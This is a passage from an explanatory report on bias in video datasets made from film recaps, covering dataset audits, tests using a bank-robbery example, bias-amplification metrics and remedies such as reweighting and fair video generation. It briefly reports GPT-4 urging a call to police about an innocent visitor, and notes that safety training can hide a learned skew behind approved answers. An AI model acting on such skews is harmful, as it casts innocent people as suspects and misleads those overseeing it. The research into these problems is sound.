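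Such labels can still reveal large patterns. Girrbach and colleagues found that men and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern were linked with crime-related content more often than expected. They also found that how often gender and various descriptions occurred together in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two models trained on it. This result is good evidence that auditing a dataset can reveal something about a model trained on it, although it concerns images and gender, not films and crime.

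### RESOUND and the other meaning of representation bias

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, use "representation bias" to mean something different from a mismatch with real life. For them, a representation is a set of features that a model extracts from a video, such as its objects or background. A dataset is biased toward the background if the background alone is enough to predict the action:

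*bias = ln(accuracy using only those features ÷ accuracy of random guessing)*

To measure this for scenery, Li and colleagues used a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of places to turn each frame into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the action from these numbers and averaged its predictions over 25 frames per clip. In UCF101, a dataset with 101 actions, the classifier predicted the right action from scenery alone 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) gives the score as ln(59.7 ÷ 1.0), or 4.09.

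The accuracies in the table below are calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Actions | Guessing | Scenery alone | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood2 (film clips) | 10 | 10% | about 50% | 1.61 |
| Charades (everyday activities) | 157 | 0.63% | about 5% | 2.01 |
| Kinetics (varied actions) | 400 | 0.25% | about 13% | 3.96 |
| Diving48 (competitive dives) | 48 | 2.1% | about 7% | 1.26 |

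Hollywood2 scores much lower than Kinetics, although scenery predicts the action far more often in Hollywood2's film clips. The film dataset has 10 actions, so even perfect predictions would score only 2.30. Li and colleagues note that scores tend to rise with the number of actions, so they are a poor way to compare datasets of very different kinds.

A low score doesn't mean that a dataset is realistic either. Li and colleagues built Diving48 so that the background would reveal little about which dive a clip shows, but its 18,404 dives don't measure how often people dive. In a realistic set of bank scenes, almost every scene with a counter would show ordinary banking, so the background would predict the action well and the score would be high. Adding robberies until they made up half of the scenes would probably lower the score but make the dataset much less realistic.

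### What REVISE can find

REVISE is closer to the kind of audit that could reveal typecasting. It takes a set of images with their annotations and calculates statistics about objects, people and places. Some of these go beyond simple counts. In the image dataset OpenImages, for example, men and women appeared with organs (the instrument) about equally often, but the men were more often playing them. Wang and colleagues detected this with a measure of how close a person is to an object:

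*distance = gap between their centers ÷ √(person's area × object's area)*

On frames from films, the same measure could help distinguish characters who hold guns from those who merely share a scene with one.

REVISE can measure geographic skew by dividing the number of images from each country by that country's population, which amounts to an over-representation ratio with census data as the reference. In YFCC100M, a collection of photographs from Flickr, the United States was greatly over-represented and Africa had very few images. Wang and colleagues also estimate that, for about 47% of the countries, visitors took most of the photographs. Counting images per country would not reveal this, just as counting films set in Brazil would not reveal who made them.

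REVISE can't recognize a robbery that unfolds over several shots. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) notes that it is also limited to the annotations that come with a dataset. Those annotations can be skewed too. When people in OpenImages were too small for their gender to be visible, annotators labeled 69% of them as male. *GELDA* (2023) describes a tool that generates the labels with language and vision models, which makes it more flexible but less accurate.

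### Newer tools for video

Recent tools automate more of the labeling for video, but the ones described here don't compare how often events occur in a dataset with how often they occur in real life. Shvetsova and colleagues extended the RESOUND approach to 12 video datasets by testing how much a model can work out from text descriptions of the frames. For LSMDC's film clips, the task was to find the clip that matches a caption. The model found the right clip 13.6% of the time from a list of objects, 17.0% from a full description and 5.5% from verbs alone.

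They also separate two reasons why an object might reveal an action. A piano suggests piano playing to anyone, but a bouquet of flowers suggests applying makeup only to a model that has learned this link from a particular dataset. They compared a language model's guesses from objects alone with those of a classifier trained on the dataset. On UCF101, the language model's accuracy was 63.3% and the classifier's was 80.3%. A similar comparison might show whether recaps teach a model to connect bank counters with robbery. It could understate the effect, though, because the language model may already have learned the same link from film plots.

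Cai and colleagues also measure how stable demographic labels are in generated videos. They label 16 frames per video and calculate the percentage that match the most common label. In a recap, the people on screen change with almost every cut, so researchers would have to apply this measure within single clips. A low percentage within a clip would suggest that the labels are too unreliable to count.

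## Testing what a trained model has learned

To find out what a model has learned from a skewed dataset, researchers need separate tests of its estimates of how often events happen, its predictions of what happens next in ordinary scenes, and its judgments of whether acts are acceptable. A model can do well on one test and badly on another.

Models gave similarly mixed answers about the home-security footage that Jain, Calacci and Wilson showed them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces one case. When asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 answered that a person near a door was only reading some papers. When asked whether to call the police, it recommended calling them, saying the person was lingering suspiciously and seemed to be going through someone else's mail. Human annotators saw a visitor waiting for the resident to answer the door.

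### Three questions about a person entering a bank

| Test | What the model receives | Question | Sign of a skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Text only | Out of a million visits to American bank branches, in how many does the visitor rob the bank? | An answer far above 1 |
| Expectation | A real clip of a woman with a large bag entering a bank, cut before she reaches the counter | What will she most likely do next? | A high probability of robbery |
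| Acceptability | A description of a person who threatens a teller and leaves with the money | How acceptable would most people here find this, from 1 to 5? | A higher rating than people give |

The reference figure in the frequency test is based on the invented number of bank visits used earlier, so only errors of a factor of ten or more would mean much. The result also depends on how researchers question the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe how often events occur without matching those frequencies in their answers. For example, a model might correctly state that a fifth of customers come to ask about a loan, but have every customer go to the cash desk when it describes 1,000 visits one at a time. Researchers should therefore ask for an estimate and also count events in repeated answers.

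In the expectation test, a single answer reveals only the model's top choice. Researchers can learn more from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of next actions:

*probability of robbery = p("rob") ÷ sum of p over all the listed actions*

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used this method to predict people's choices in games. They excluded comparisons in which either model assigned an average of less than 80% of its probability to the listed answers, because those results are unreliable.

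The acceptability test needs more than robberies, which almost any model will condemn. It should also include acts that are common but disliked, such as talking loudly on the phone in line, and acts that are rare but admired, such as pointing out that a teller has paid you too much. If a model confuses how common an act is with how much people approve of it, its approval ratings will follow its own frequency estimates more closely than they follow people's approval ratings.

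Learned norms can also affect a model's estimates of how common a behavior is. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely toward an ideal. A model's low estimate of the number of robberies might therefore partly reflect a learned norm against robbery.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A model's answers may also depend on who enters the bank. In a paired test, researchers change one attribute, such as the person's gender, ethnicity, clothing or country, and keep the rest of the scene the same. They then average the difference over many scenes:

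*effect = average of (probability of robbery in version A − probability of robbery in version B)*

Changing a person's gender in text can take a single word, as when "A man walks into a bank" becomes "A woman walks into a bank." In video, the change has to hold across hundreds of frames while the person turns, walks and passes behind other customers. Gender also shows in clothes, gait and voice. If the edit accidentally darkens the room as well, testers can't tell which change affected the model's answer.

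Photos avoid some of these problems. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), researchers edited only the faces. The five models they tested still treated groups differently, but the size and direction of the differences varied substantially between tasks and scenarios. A single question about robbery would therefore not be enough to test a model.

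Video editing tools are improving. The method in *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) can change a person's apparent age or gender, or add a beard, in an existing clip. But *FAME* (2025) reports that, without a correction, an attempt to turn a male CEO into a woman could also alter the background and leave her in a man's outfit. Even with the correction, raters gave edits of CEOs and doctors 87 and 89 for matching the description, but only 40 and 45 for visual stability.

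A model might respond to this flicker instead of the person's gender. Researchers could check by adding a placebo edit that turns one man into another man of similar age and appearance. If the placebo edit changes the model's answers as much as turning him into a woman does, the test has measured the effect of the editing rather than of gender.

Researchers can also generate both clips from scratch. Cai and colleagues designed prompts that separate the activity and setting from the actor's gender and ethnicity, although a generator may still produce a different room each time. *CounterVid* (2026) uses generated clips to reduce models' errors about actions and the order of events. Its instructions for difficult edits include the clause "Keep everything else unchanged." A similar method could produce clips of the same man handing a teller either a check or a gun, to test whether a model detects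 the difference.

Some differences in a paired test are not bias. A ski mask is evidence of a robbery, so a model should respond to it. Changing the country can change the correct answer, because norms differ. *NormViz* (2026) tests 21 models on norms from 16 countries, using generated, edited and retrieved images. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, one small model's score rose from 13.4% to 33.7%. Much of its trouble apparently came from interpreting the images, so a test of norms in video should include a text version as a control.

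Whether larger models appear more biased can depend on the questions used to test them. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested video language models on 5,008 pairs of videos and prompts about stereotypes and decisions such as hiring, and found that larger models were less fair. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) reports that larger versions of a model generally showed fewer stereotypes in a test on 1,592 videos. Both results can be right, because a model may describe people neutrally and still favor some of them for a job.

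### Film synopses written to order

Researchers can also vary one attribute at a time in the stories they ask a model to write. For *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) had two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, write 25,920 film synopses in English and French. The prompts varied the genre, the protagonist's gender, the period, the length, an adjective such as "dark", and the gender and nationality of an imagined writer. Escouflaire also used two temperatures, settings that control how random the output is. Every combination occurs once:

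*2 models × 2 languages × 2 temperatures × 5 genres × 2 lengths × 2 writer nationalities × 3 writer genders × 3 protagonist genders × 3 periods × 6 adjective settings = 25,920*

Because of this balance, stories requested with a female protagonist have the same mix of genres, languages and everything else as those requested with a male one. A difference between the two groups therefore can't come from, for example, one group having more romances.

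The findings about characters are preliminary. In the action synopses, mercenaries and detectives were more often men, while hackers and journalists were more often women. Words such as "deadly" and "underworld" were more typical of synopses the models were prompted to write as a man, while "mother" and "closer" were more typical of those they were prompted to write as a woman. Escouflaire leaves the comparison with human-written synopses for later, so these results can't show whether the models exaggerate the stereotypes in real films.

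It is also unclear whether the models followed the prompts. The paper's example prompt specifies a male protagonist, but the synopsis shown as the output is about a female spy named Colette. Either the model did not follow the instruction or the example is mislabeled. Llama-3-8B extracted the characters' genders and jobs from the synopses, which may have introduced further errors.

The same design could compare a model trained on recaps with one trained on everyday video. Researchers would give both models the same story prompts and count the robberies in the results. Some prompts would need to leave the genre open, because exactly a fifth of the synopses in CroCoSyn are assigned the crime genre, so the overall amount of crime in it partly reflects Escouflaire's design.

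### Measuring bias amplification

If a model's answers are skewed, researchers may want to know whether it has copied the skew in its training data or made it worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a formula for this. For women and cooking, it starts with

*bias score = cooking images with a woman ÷ cooking images with a woman or a man*

The score was 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the model's predictions for new images, so the model amplified the skew by 0.18. (The abstract gives the figures as 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) The average over all activities is

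*mean amplification = sum of (score in predictions − score in training data) ÷ number of activities*

The sum includes only pairs in which the group has more than an equal share of the activity in the training data (more than 0.5 when there are two groups). Across 212 activities, the mean was 0.050. The model was far simpler than current ones, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several problems with the formula. In one image dataset, the formula treated ovens as associated with men because men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens. But men made up about 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens were associated with women. The result also depended on the cutoff at which the model labeled somebody a man. When they adjusted the cutoff so that the model predicted the right overall share of men, the measured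 amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

The formula also mixes two kinds of error. A model might report an activity because of the person's gender, or report a gender because of the activity. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately:

*effect of group on activity = P(model reports activity | group) − P(activity | group)*

*effect of activity on group = P(model reports group | activity) − P(group | activity)*

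Here *P(activity | group)* is the share of the group's images that show the activity. The metric reverses the sign for pairs that occur together less often than chance would predict, so a positive result always means amplification. The final scores are averages over all pairs. *DPA* (2024), a later metric, keeps the two directions separate.

The model over-reported men in images that contained keyboards, putting them in 78% of those images when the true figure was 70%. It did not over-report keyboards in images of men, where it reported them in 0.20% of images and the true figure was 0.32%. Men's share of keyboard images, which was 70% in the data and 83% in the predictions, doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. In bank footage, the first kind would be assuming that a masked robber is a man. The second would be reporting a robbery because the customer is a man, and only that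 error turns an innocent customer into a suspect.

Amplification is a poor test of the warning about bank robberies because it compares a model with a chosen baseline, usually its training data. If 60% of the bank scenes in a set of recaps show robberies, a model that predicts a robbery in 60% of all bank scenes has not amplified the bias, but it would still greatly overestimate how often real banks are robbed. Wang and Russakovsky also found that amplification depended on the baseline when they tested which pronouns a language model linked with occupations. The same answers showed amplification of 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and none compared with American employment figures.

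### Norms in everyday video

A benchmark based on real footage can test whether a model recognizes appropriate behavior outside films. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so helping conflicts with staying safe. The model must choose the most appropriate of five next actions and the best reason for it, and identify every sensible action.

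People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time with the video. Without it, the model scored 22.1%, below the 25.3% it would have scored by always giving the same answer, so the wording of the questions provided few clues to the answers. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene.

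*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores for choosing the action, based on 543 of the questions. It replaces the fifth option, "none of the above", with either an action from an unrelated video or something happening in the scene.

| Fifth option | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7% | 66.9% |
| Action from another video | 57.5% | 62.6% |
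| Action seen in the same scene | 42.4% | 32.4% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the 53.7%, which also required the right reason and covered all the questions. The sharp drop in the last row suggests that models tend to choose the action that somebody else in the video is taking. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a failure to take the camera wearer's point of view. It doesn't show that the models would rate the action as acceptable. But a model asked "What should you do next?" during a robbery might choose the robber's action for the same reason, so questions in an acceptability test should refer to a specific person instead of "you".

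In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's answers, partly because the answers gave too little weight to safety. Rezaei and colleagues report that the published version of EgoNormia includes a verified subset of 200 questions. The benchmark introduced in *NoRA* has models propose actions and link them to visible facts and reasons. Many everyday situations have no single correct answer. When two people annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to choose.

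EgoNormia could test whether a model trained on recaps has learned poor manners or poor judgement about safety. It would reveal little about what the model has learned about bank robbery, because its clips mostly show everyday activities. The model could also score low because it has trouble understanding first-person video, which films rarely use. To check for this, researchers would need to compare its score with its accuracy on simple factual questions about the same clips.

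### The missing experiment

A direct test of the warning would start with several identical copies of a small video language model. Researchers would leave one copy alone and train the others on equal amounts of material:

- The recap model learns from 1,000 hours of recaps.
- The everyday model learns from 1,000 hours of unstaged everyday video.
- The labeled model learns from the same recaps, each marked as fiction.

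The untouched copy is necessary because training on everyday video can also change a model. When Jung and colleagues trained five open models further on first-person footage, the models' average score on EgoGapBench fell from 29.9% to 18.2%. If the model trained on recaps differs from the one trained on everyday video, comparing each with the untouched copy shows which of them has changed.

Researchers would then run the three tests on all the models, using clips of real banks that none had seen in training. They should also test the models on new recaps. If the recap model doesn't predict more robberies than the others even on those, it hasn't learned the skew, and finding no difference on real footage would mean little.

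The table shows how to interpret the recap model's results, compared with both the everyday model and the untouched copy.

| Estimated number of robberies | Expectation of robbery in real clips | Approval of robbery | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | Consistent with the warning in its strongest form |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | The model misjudges what is common, not what is acceptable |
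| Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged | The model knows the facts but continues real scenes like a film |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | The way recaps portray robbers probably changed its judgement |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Evidence against the warning, for this model and amount of training |

If the labeled model is less skewed than the recap model, the label has helped it distinguish fiction from real life, but if the two are equally skewed, the label has not been enough.

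Higher results on all three tests wouldn't prove that the model inferred approval from frequency, because the recaps might also present robbers sympathetically. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two more copies of the model on sets of recaps that differ only in the number of robberies, with the same percentage of robbers condemned in each set. If approval rises with the number of robberies, the model is treating what is frequent as acceptable. If it doesn't, the strongest form of the warning is wrong for that model, even if the model greatly overestimates how common robbery is.

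The researchers should decide in advance how small a difference they will treat as no difference. If one model predicts a crime for 10% of clips and another for 15%, they would need nearly 700 independent clips per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also train each version several times, because Wang and Russakovsky found that measures of bias can vary greatly between training runs that produce equally accurate models.

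### Other explanations for a difference

The base model may already have learned about robberies from film synopses, news and crime statistics. Starting every copy from the same model makes the comparison fair, but that earlier knowledge could hide an effect that would appear in a model trained only on recaps. Repeating the experiment with a small model trained from scratch would help show whether it does.

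Narration is harder to control, because a model might learn to predict drama from a recap narrator's style as well as from the events. One solution is to have the same writers narrate both sets in a similar style and at the same length. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), a model trained on norm-breaking text used 2.1 times as many words about self-interest in its explanations as one trained on norm-following text. But its training examples were also 2.3 times as long, which may account for some of the difference.

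Prompt wording can itself skew the results, for instance if a question sounds like a request for a story. Researchers should use several wordings and report the results for each, since an effect that appears with only one may be due more to the wording than to the training.

Safety training can hide a skew by teaching a model to give answers that people approve of. Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of models, before and after such training, predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the earlier versions predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later versions did better on one-round games and simple lotteries, where people's behavior is closer to what theory recommends. None of these games involved crime, but the results suggest that a model's answers after safety training can be a poor guide to what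 it has learned about how people behave. Researchers should therefore run the three tests both before and after safety training. If the skew disappears only from the acceptability answers, the model may still predict a robbery when shown a customer with a large bag.

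## Reducing the bias in data, training and use

A developer who finds that a model predicts robberies too often can change the data, the training or how people use the model. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from studies of image captions, text models, and the gender and ethnicity of people in generated videos, so applying it to events such as bank robberies takes some guesswork.

### Filming ordinary life

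The most direct remedy is to collect the footage that films leave out. This footage is hard to find online because people have no reason to upload boring videos that nobody will watch, as Sigurdsson, Varol and colleagues (2016) point out in *Hollywood in Homes*. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to make such videos at home. Workers were given a type of room, five objects and five actions, and wrote a short, realistic scene using two of the objects and two of the actions. Workers then acted out the scenes in videos of about 30 seconds, and others checked that each video matched its script. The dataset, Charades, contains 9,848 videos of 267 people doing things like folding towels and opening refrigerators.

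Nobody accepted the filming job for Charades until the team offered $3 per video. Bonuses for new and returning workers let the team cut the base payment to about $1, and base payments made up 65% of the total cost. The dataset's roughly 82 hours of video therefore cost about $15,000, not counting the labeling of actions. At the same rate, matching the 2,136 hours of recaps in M-SyMoN would cost about $390,000. A company that trains commercial models could easily afford this, though it would be a lot for a university team.

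Charades shows ordinary events but not how often they happen. The team gave workers randomly chosen objects and actions to write scripts with, so the words in the scripts occur at fairly even rates, whereas in life a few activities fill most of the day. The team drew up its list of objects and actions by analyzing 549 film scripts, so activities that never appear in films were less likely to be included. An estimated 73% of the videos came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

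The Charades videos all take place in homes, so none of them show a bank visit. Adding them to a set of recaps, like adding the cooking scenes in the earlier example, wouldn't change how often a model expects a robbery in a bank.

*Charades-Ego* (2018) describes a later collection made in the same way, with 68.8 hours of video of people acting out scripts, filmed from both third-person and first-person views. Ego4D, the source of EgoNormia's clips, depends less on acting because participants wore cameras during their daily activities. Such recordings should show events at closer to their real frequencies. But people who know they are recording probably leave out arguments, illness and places that forbid filming, which may include banks. To correct a model's predictions about what happens in a bank, a developer would need footage from banks, such as security recordings, and a way to protect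 customers' privacy.

### Asking annotators for what they usually leave out

Ordinary footage helps less if its captions leave out the ordinary parts. Kamath and colleagues, who found that larger models don't make up for such omissions, also tested whether better instructions for caption writers could prevent them. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions, three from existing datasets. The table shows how many captions contained each kind of information.

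| Instructions | Position | Counting | Absence | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: no request for any of these | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5: asks for positions and counts | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo: asks for positions and counts | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| The team's own: asks for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

Annotators mostly described what the instructions asked for. In a separate test, requiring longer captions produced more of what annotators already tended to mention, but not what they tended to leave out. So an annotator describing a clip set in a bank would probably not mention that the customer waited in line and left without incident unless the instructions asked for routine actions.

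Adding this request to the instructions takes little effort, though longer captions take more time to write. It can't make up for events the film never showed, such as a bank visit. The test used photographs, so its results may not hold for video, where annotators have many more events to choose from.

### Giving ordinary clips more weight

A developer can also keep the same clips and make some count more than others. During training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each clip by

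*weight = the event's share in real life ÷ its share in the dataset*

Each event's weight is the inverse of its over-representation ratio. If robberies are 200,000 times more common in the recaps than in real life, each one gets a weight of 0.000005. With accurate weights, next-token prediction pushes the model toward the real-life frequency instead of the frequency in the recaps.

The cost is that the dataset effectively shrinks. Statisticians estimate its remaining value with

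*effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights*

Suppose a dataset contains 9,500 dramatic clips with a weight of 0.01 and 500 everyday clips with a weight of 1. The weights add up to 595 and their squares to 500.95, so the 10,000 clips have an effective sample size of 595² / 500.95, or about 707 equally weighted clips.

Even then, the dramatic clips account for 95 of the total weight of 595, or 16%. To reduce their share to 0.1%, the developer would have to lower the weight of each dramatic clip to about 0.00005, which would reduce the effective sample size to 501. The model would then learn almost entirely from the everyday clips, much as if the developer had deleted the dramatic ones.

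The everyday clips may also be unusual. Films seldom show a bank visit unless it matters to the plot, so many of the visits without a robbery may involve characters who discover that their savings are gone. Reweighting makes the model depend more on these scenes. It also can't add events that fiction never shows, because it only changes how much existing clips count.

A clip's weight applies to everything in it. If most of the women in a dataset's bank scenes are hostages, giving robberies less weight also gives less weight to women in banks. The developer could calculate weights for combinations of event and gender, but some combinations would have very few clips.

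For a model that estimates probabilities, the developer can correct the answer instead of the data:

*corrected odds = model's odds × (real-life odds ÷ odds in the training data)*

Suppose again that 20 of every 100 bank visits in the recaps are robberies (odds of 0.25), and that robbers are 100 times as likely as other customers to wear a mask. A model that has learned this from the recaps puts the odds that a masked customer is a robber at 25, a probability of 96%. Correcting for a real rate of one robbery per million visits reduces the odds to 25 × (0.000001 ÷ 0.25), or 0.0001, a probability of 0.01%.

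This correction follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and it doesn't require discarding any clips. But it works only if the model's probabilities are accurate for recaps and a mask is equally strong evidence of a robbery in films and in life. The second condition may not hold, since many real robbers hand over a note and may not wear a mask.

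### Removing crimes from the data

Sun and colleagues filtered M-SyMoN for offensive phrases, but this does little to change how often particular events appear in it. A developer who wanted fewer robberies could instead remove the clips or recaps that show them. Removing videos is cheaper than filming ordinary life, but the developer has to identify the right ones. With the classifier in the earlier audit example, deleting every flagged recap would remove about 145 recaps without a bank robbery and leave in about 17 with one.

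A more serious problem is that removing crimes also removes people's reactions to them. In the earlier example, 27 of the 30 judgements on robbers were condemnations and 3 were admiring. A filter might delete every passage with words such as "thief" or "steal". People often use these words to condemn someone, while an admiring narrator may talk about "the job" or "the plan". If the filter removes 26 of the condemnations and 1 of the admiring judgements, the share of condemnations falls from 90% to 33%, and the remaining data presents crime more favorably than the original did.

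Those numbers are invented, but Harrison and Riedl's bank robbery experiment had a similar loss when an automatic step removed the police from the stories. A model that never sees a robbery also can't learn to recognize one, so it would be useless for security footage.

Adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced models' bad choices much more than removing most text about AI did. For recaps, this would mean keeping the robberies and adding stories that show the harm to the victims or the robbers' regret. But the result may not carry over from text about AI to stories about human crime.

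### Labeling fiction as fiction

Developers can keep all the clips and label each one with its source. The text for one clip could begin with "feature film, crime, United States, 1995" and the text for another with "security camera, Canada, 2024". The model could then learn different expectations for films and for real life. Models can often recognize fiction without labels, but a 2.4-second clip may contain no clue that it is fictional.

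Developers already do something similar with text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The researchers leave the names out for the last 10%, because a model trained only with domain names performs worse without them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes adding the type of content, language, subject area and source. The report presents this as a way to make learning more efficient, not to reduce bias.

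Labels can also make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on text generated from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels did better on tasks with long prompts but worse on tasks with short ones, because they were less able to work out hidden properties of a text from a small sample. If the same happens with video, a model trained on labeled recaps could be worse than one trained without labels at recognizing an unlabeled two-second clip as fiction. Leaving the labels out for part of the training might reduce this problem.

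These three works concern text, not video. The most relevant evidence about fiction, the experiment by Nutter and colleagues, also concerns text. In that experiment, a tag on each document reduced the model's confusion of fiction with fact but did not eliminate it.

A model learns nothing from a label that every clip shares. A dataset made up only of recaps, all marked "film", has no real bank visits for comparison. The developer would have to add real footage, though perhaps less than reweighting would need, because the model could still learn from the films at full weight.

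A dataset builder should record when a film's story takes place as well as when the film came out, because a film from 2020 may be set in the 1930s. Otherwise the model could learn that details from the 1930s, such as the cars people drove, were typical of 2020.

### Training on people's judgements

The remedies so far mainly affect what a model learns to treat as common. To correct what it learns to treat as acceptable, a developer can train it on acts that people have judged, such as threatening a teller (unacceptable) or returning money that the teller overpaid (admirable). Each example includes the judgment, so the model doesn't have to infer it from how often the act occurs.

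In the *Goofus & Gallant* experiments, models didn't reliably apply what they learned from the comic strip to other plots until they were also trained on labeled examples of those plots. A developer would therefore need to ask people whether they approve of the acts in the kinds of scenes the model will encounter, not whether those acts surprise them. With these judgements, the model might still overestimate how common robberies are.

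For video generation, developers more often use people's preferences between images. Cai and colleagues showed that artificial preferences can push a video model toward men or women. They also tuned the same model with three existing reward models. The table shows men's share of the people in the output, converted from the team's scores, and an ethnic diversity index on which a nearly even mix scores about 0.85.

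| Reward model used for tuning | Men | Ethnic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.143 |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% | 0.126 |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% | 0.098 |
| PickScore | 69% | 0.147 |

HPSv2.1 did the most to balance men and women but also reduced ethnic diversity the most. When prompts left ethnicity open, the untuned model produced some recognizably Black and East Asian people. After tuning with either version of HPS, the team's classifiers detected no one from either group. A developer who measured only gender would have judged HPSv2.1 the best.

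Tuning also made the people in the videos more consistent from frame to frame. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which a person's apparent gender never changed rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Because the videos improved technically as they became more skewed, someone comparing their quality could easily prefer the more biased model.

Cai and colleagues trained a reward model to favor women. They argue that neutral rewards would not correct the video model's existing bias toward men. The developer then has to decide how strongly the rewards should favor women and when to stop. Cai and colleagues warn that what counts as fair representation depends on context, and they recommend consulting the affected communities.

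### Correcting generated videos

A user who can't retrain a video model can still change the prompt. Sun, Saxon and colleagues did this in their audit of Sora, where they extended prompts about occupations and academic awards with instructions to avoid bias. The instructions brought occupations associated with men or white people close to neutral. But they also moved results toward women and Black people where the videos already leaned that way. Nurses and elementary school teachers became more strongly associated with women, and janitors and postal workers shifted from a slight association with white people to one with Black people. A general request for less bias doesn't include a target, so the model can overcorrect.

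*FAIRT2V* describes a more precise correction inside the model. For a prompt about a nurse, the method also encodes "male nurse" and "female nurse", then shifts the numbers that represent the original prompt away from whichever version they resemble more. It uses the shifted numbers only in the early steps of generation, which largely determine who appears, then restores the original numbers to keep the motion smooth.

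The researchers compared this with a simpler method that adds "male person" or "female person" to the prompt at random. They generated 60 videos per occupation with the Open-Sora model. The table shows the share of the more common gender, calculated from the team's scores, which are based on human labels.

| Occupation | No correction | Random gender in prompt | FAIRT2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 58% | 78% |
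| Doctor | 96% | about 50% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 61% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 56% | 62% |

Naming a gender at random produced a more even balance than FAIRT2V, but among the corrected videos, viewers most often ranked FAIRT2V's highest for quality. When Google's Gemini labeled the teacher videos, both methods appeared to have made them less balanced, which would be overcorrection, but human labels don't show this.

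FAIRT2V failed more clearly when the researchers applied it to T5, another text encoder in Open-Sora. The videos of CEOs and doctors were about as unbalanced as without correction, and those of nurses and teachers were more unbalanced. The researchers attribute this to too strong a correction. Their method also covers only men and women.

Neither method checks its own results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add this step in *Mem2Fair*, a system that keeps a running count of men and women in each occupation. If the target is an even split, with 40% to 60% men acceptable, and 75% of the doctors so far have been men, the system rewrites the next prompt to ask for a female doctor. When the share of men is within the acceptable range, it picks a gender at random according to the target. After each video is generated, a classifier labels the doctor's gender and the system updates the count.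 Mem2Fair doesn't need access to the video model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

The figures below are averages over occupations, converted from the team's bias scores, with eight videos per occupation.

| Video model | More common gender, before | More common gender, after |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 88.4% | 55.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 79.9% | 52.5% |
| Kling v2.6 | 93.9% | 57.3% |
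| Wan2.2, 25 held-out occupations | 87.5% | 67.3% |

If a coin toss decided the gender of the person in each of eight videos, the more common gender would make up about 64% of them on average, because chance usually doesn't give an even split. Mem2Fair does better than this on the main set of occupations because it compensates for earlier results. On the held-out occupations, it does slightly worse than a coin toss but much better than the uncorrected model. Quality fell slightly, with Wan2.2's average score dropping from 0.907 to 0.898.

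Counting gender separately for each occupation matters because too many male engineers can cancel out too many female nurses in a combined count. When the team used one count for all occupations, the overall balance remained fairly good, but the more common gender within each occupation averaged 74%. The team also tested a target of one-quarter men, so a developer could use the real share of men in each job as the target instead of an even split.

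Some bias corrections make it harder to generate images of the group that used to dominate. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) notes that an image generator adjusted to show more female doctors often struggles to produce a male one when a user explicitly asks for him. Tests should therefore include prompts that name a group as well as prompts that don't. Mem2Fair leaves prompts that name a group unchanged.

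All these methods change who appears in a video but not what happens in it. A generator could produce equal numbers of male and female bank tellers and still show most of them being robbed. A system like Mem2Fair could also count robberies and request an ordinary visit when there have been too many. But at one robbery per million visits, almost any series of videos should contain none, so the simplest rule would be to show a robbery only when the user asks for one.

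### Documenting the data and limiting its use

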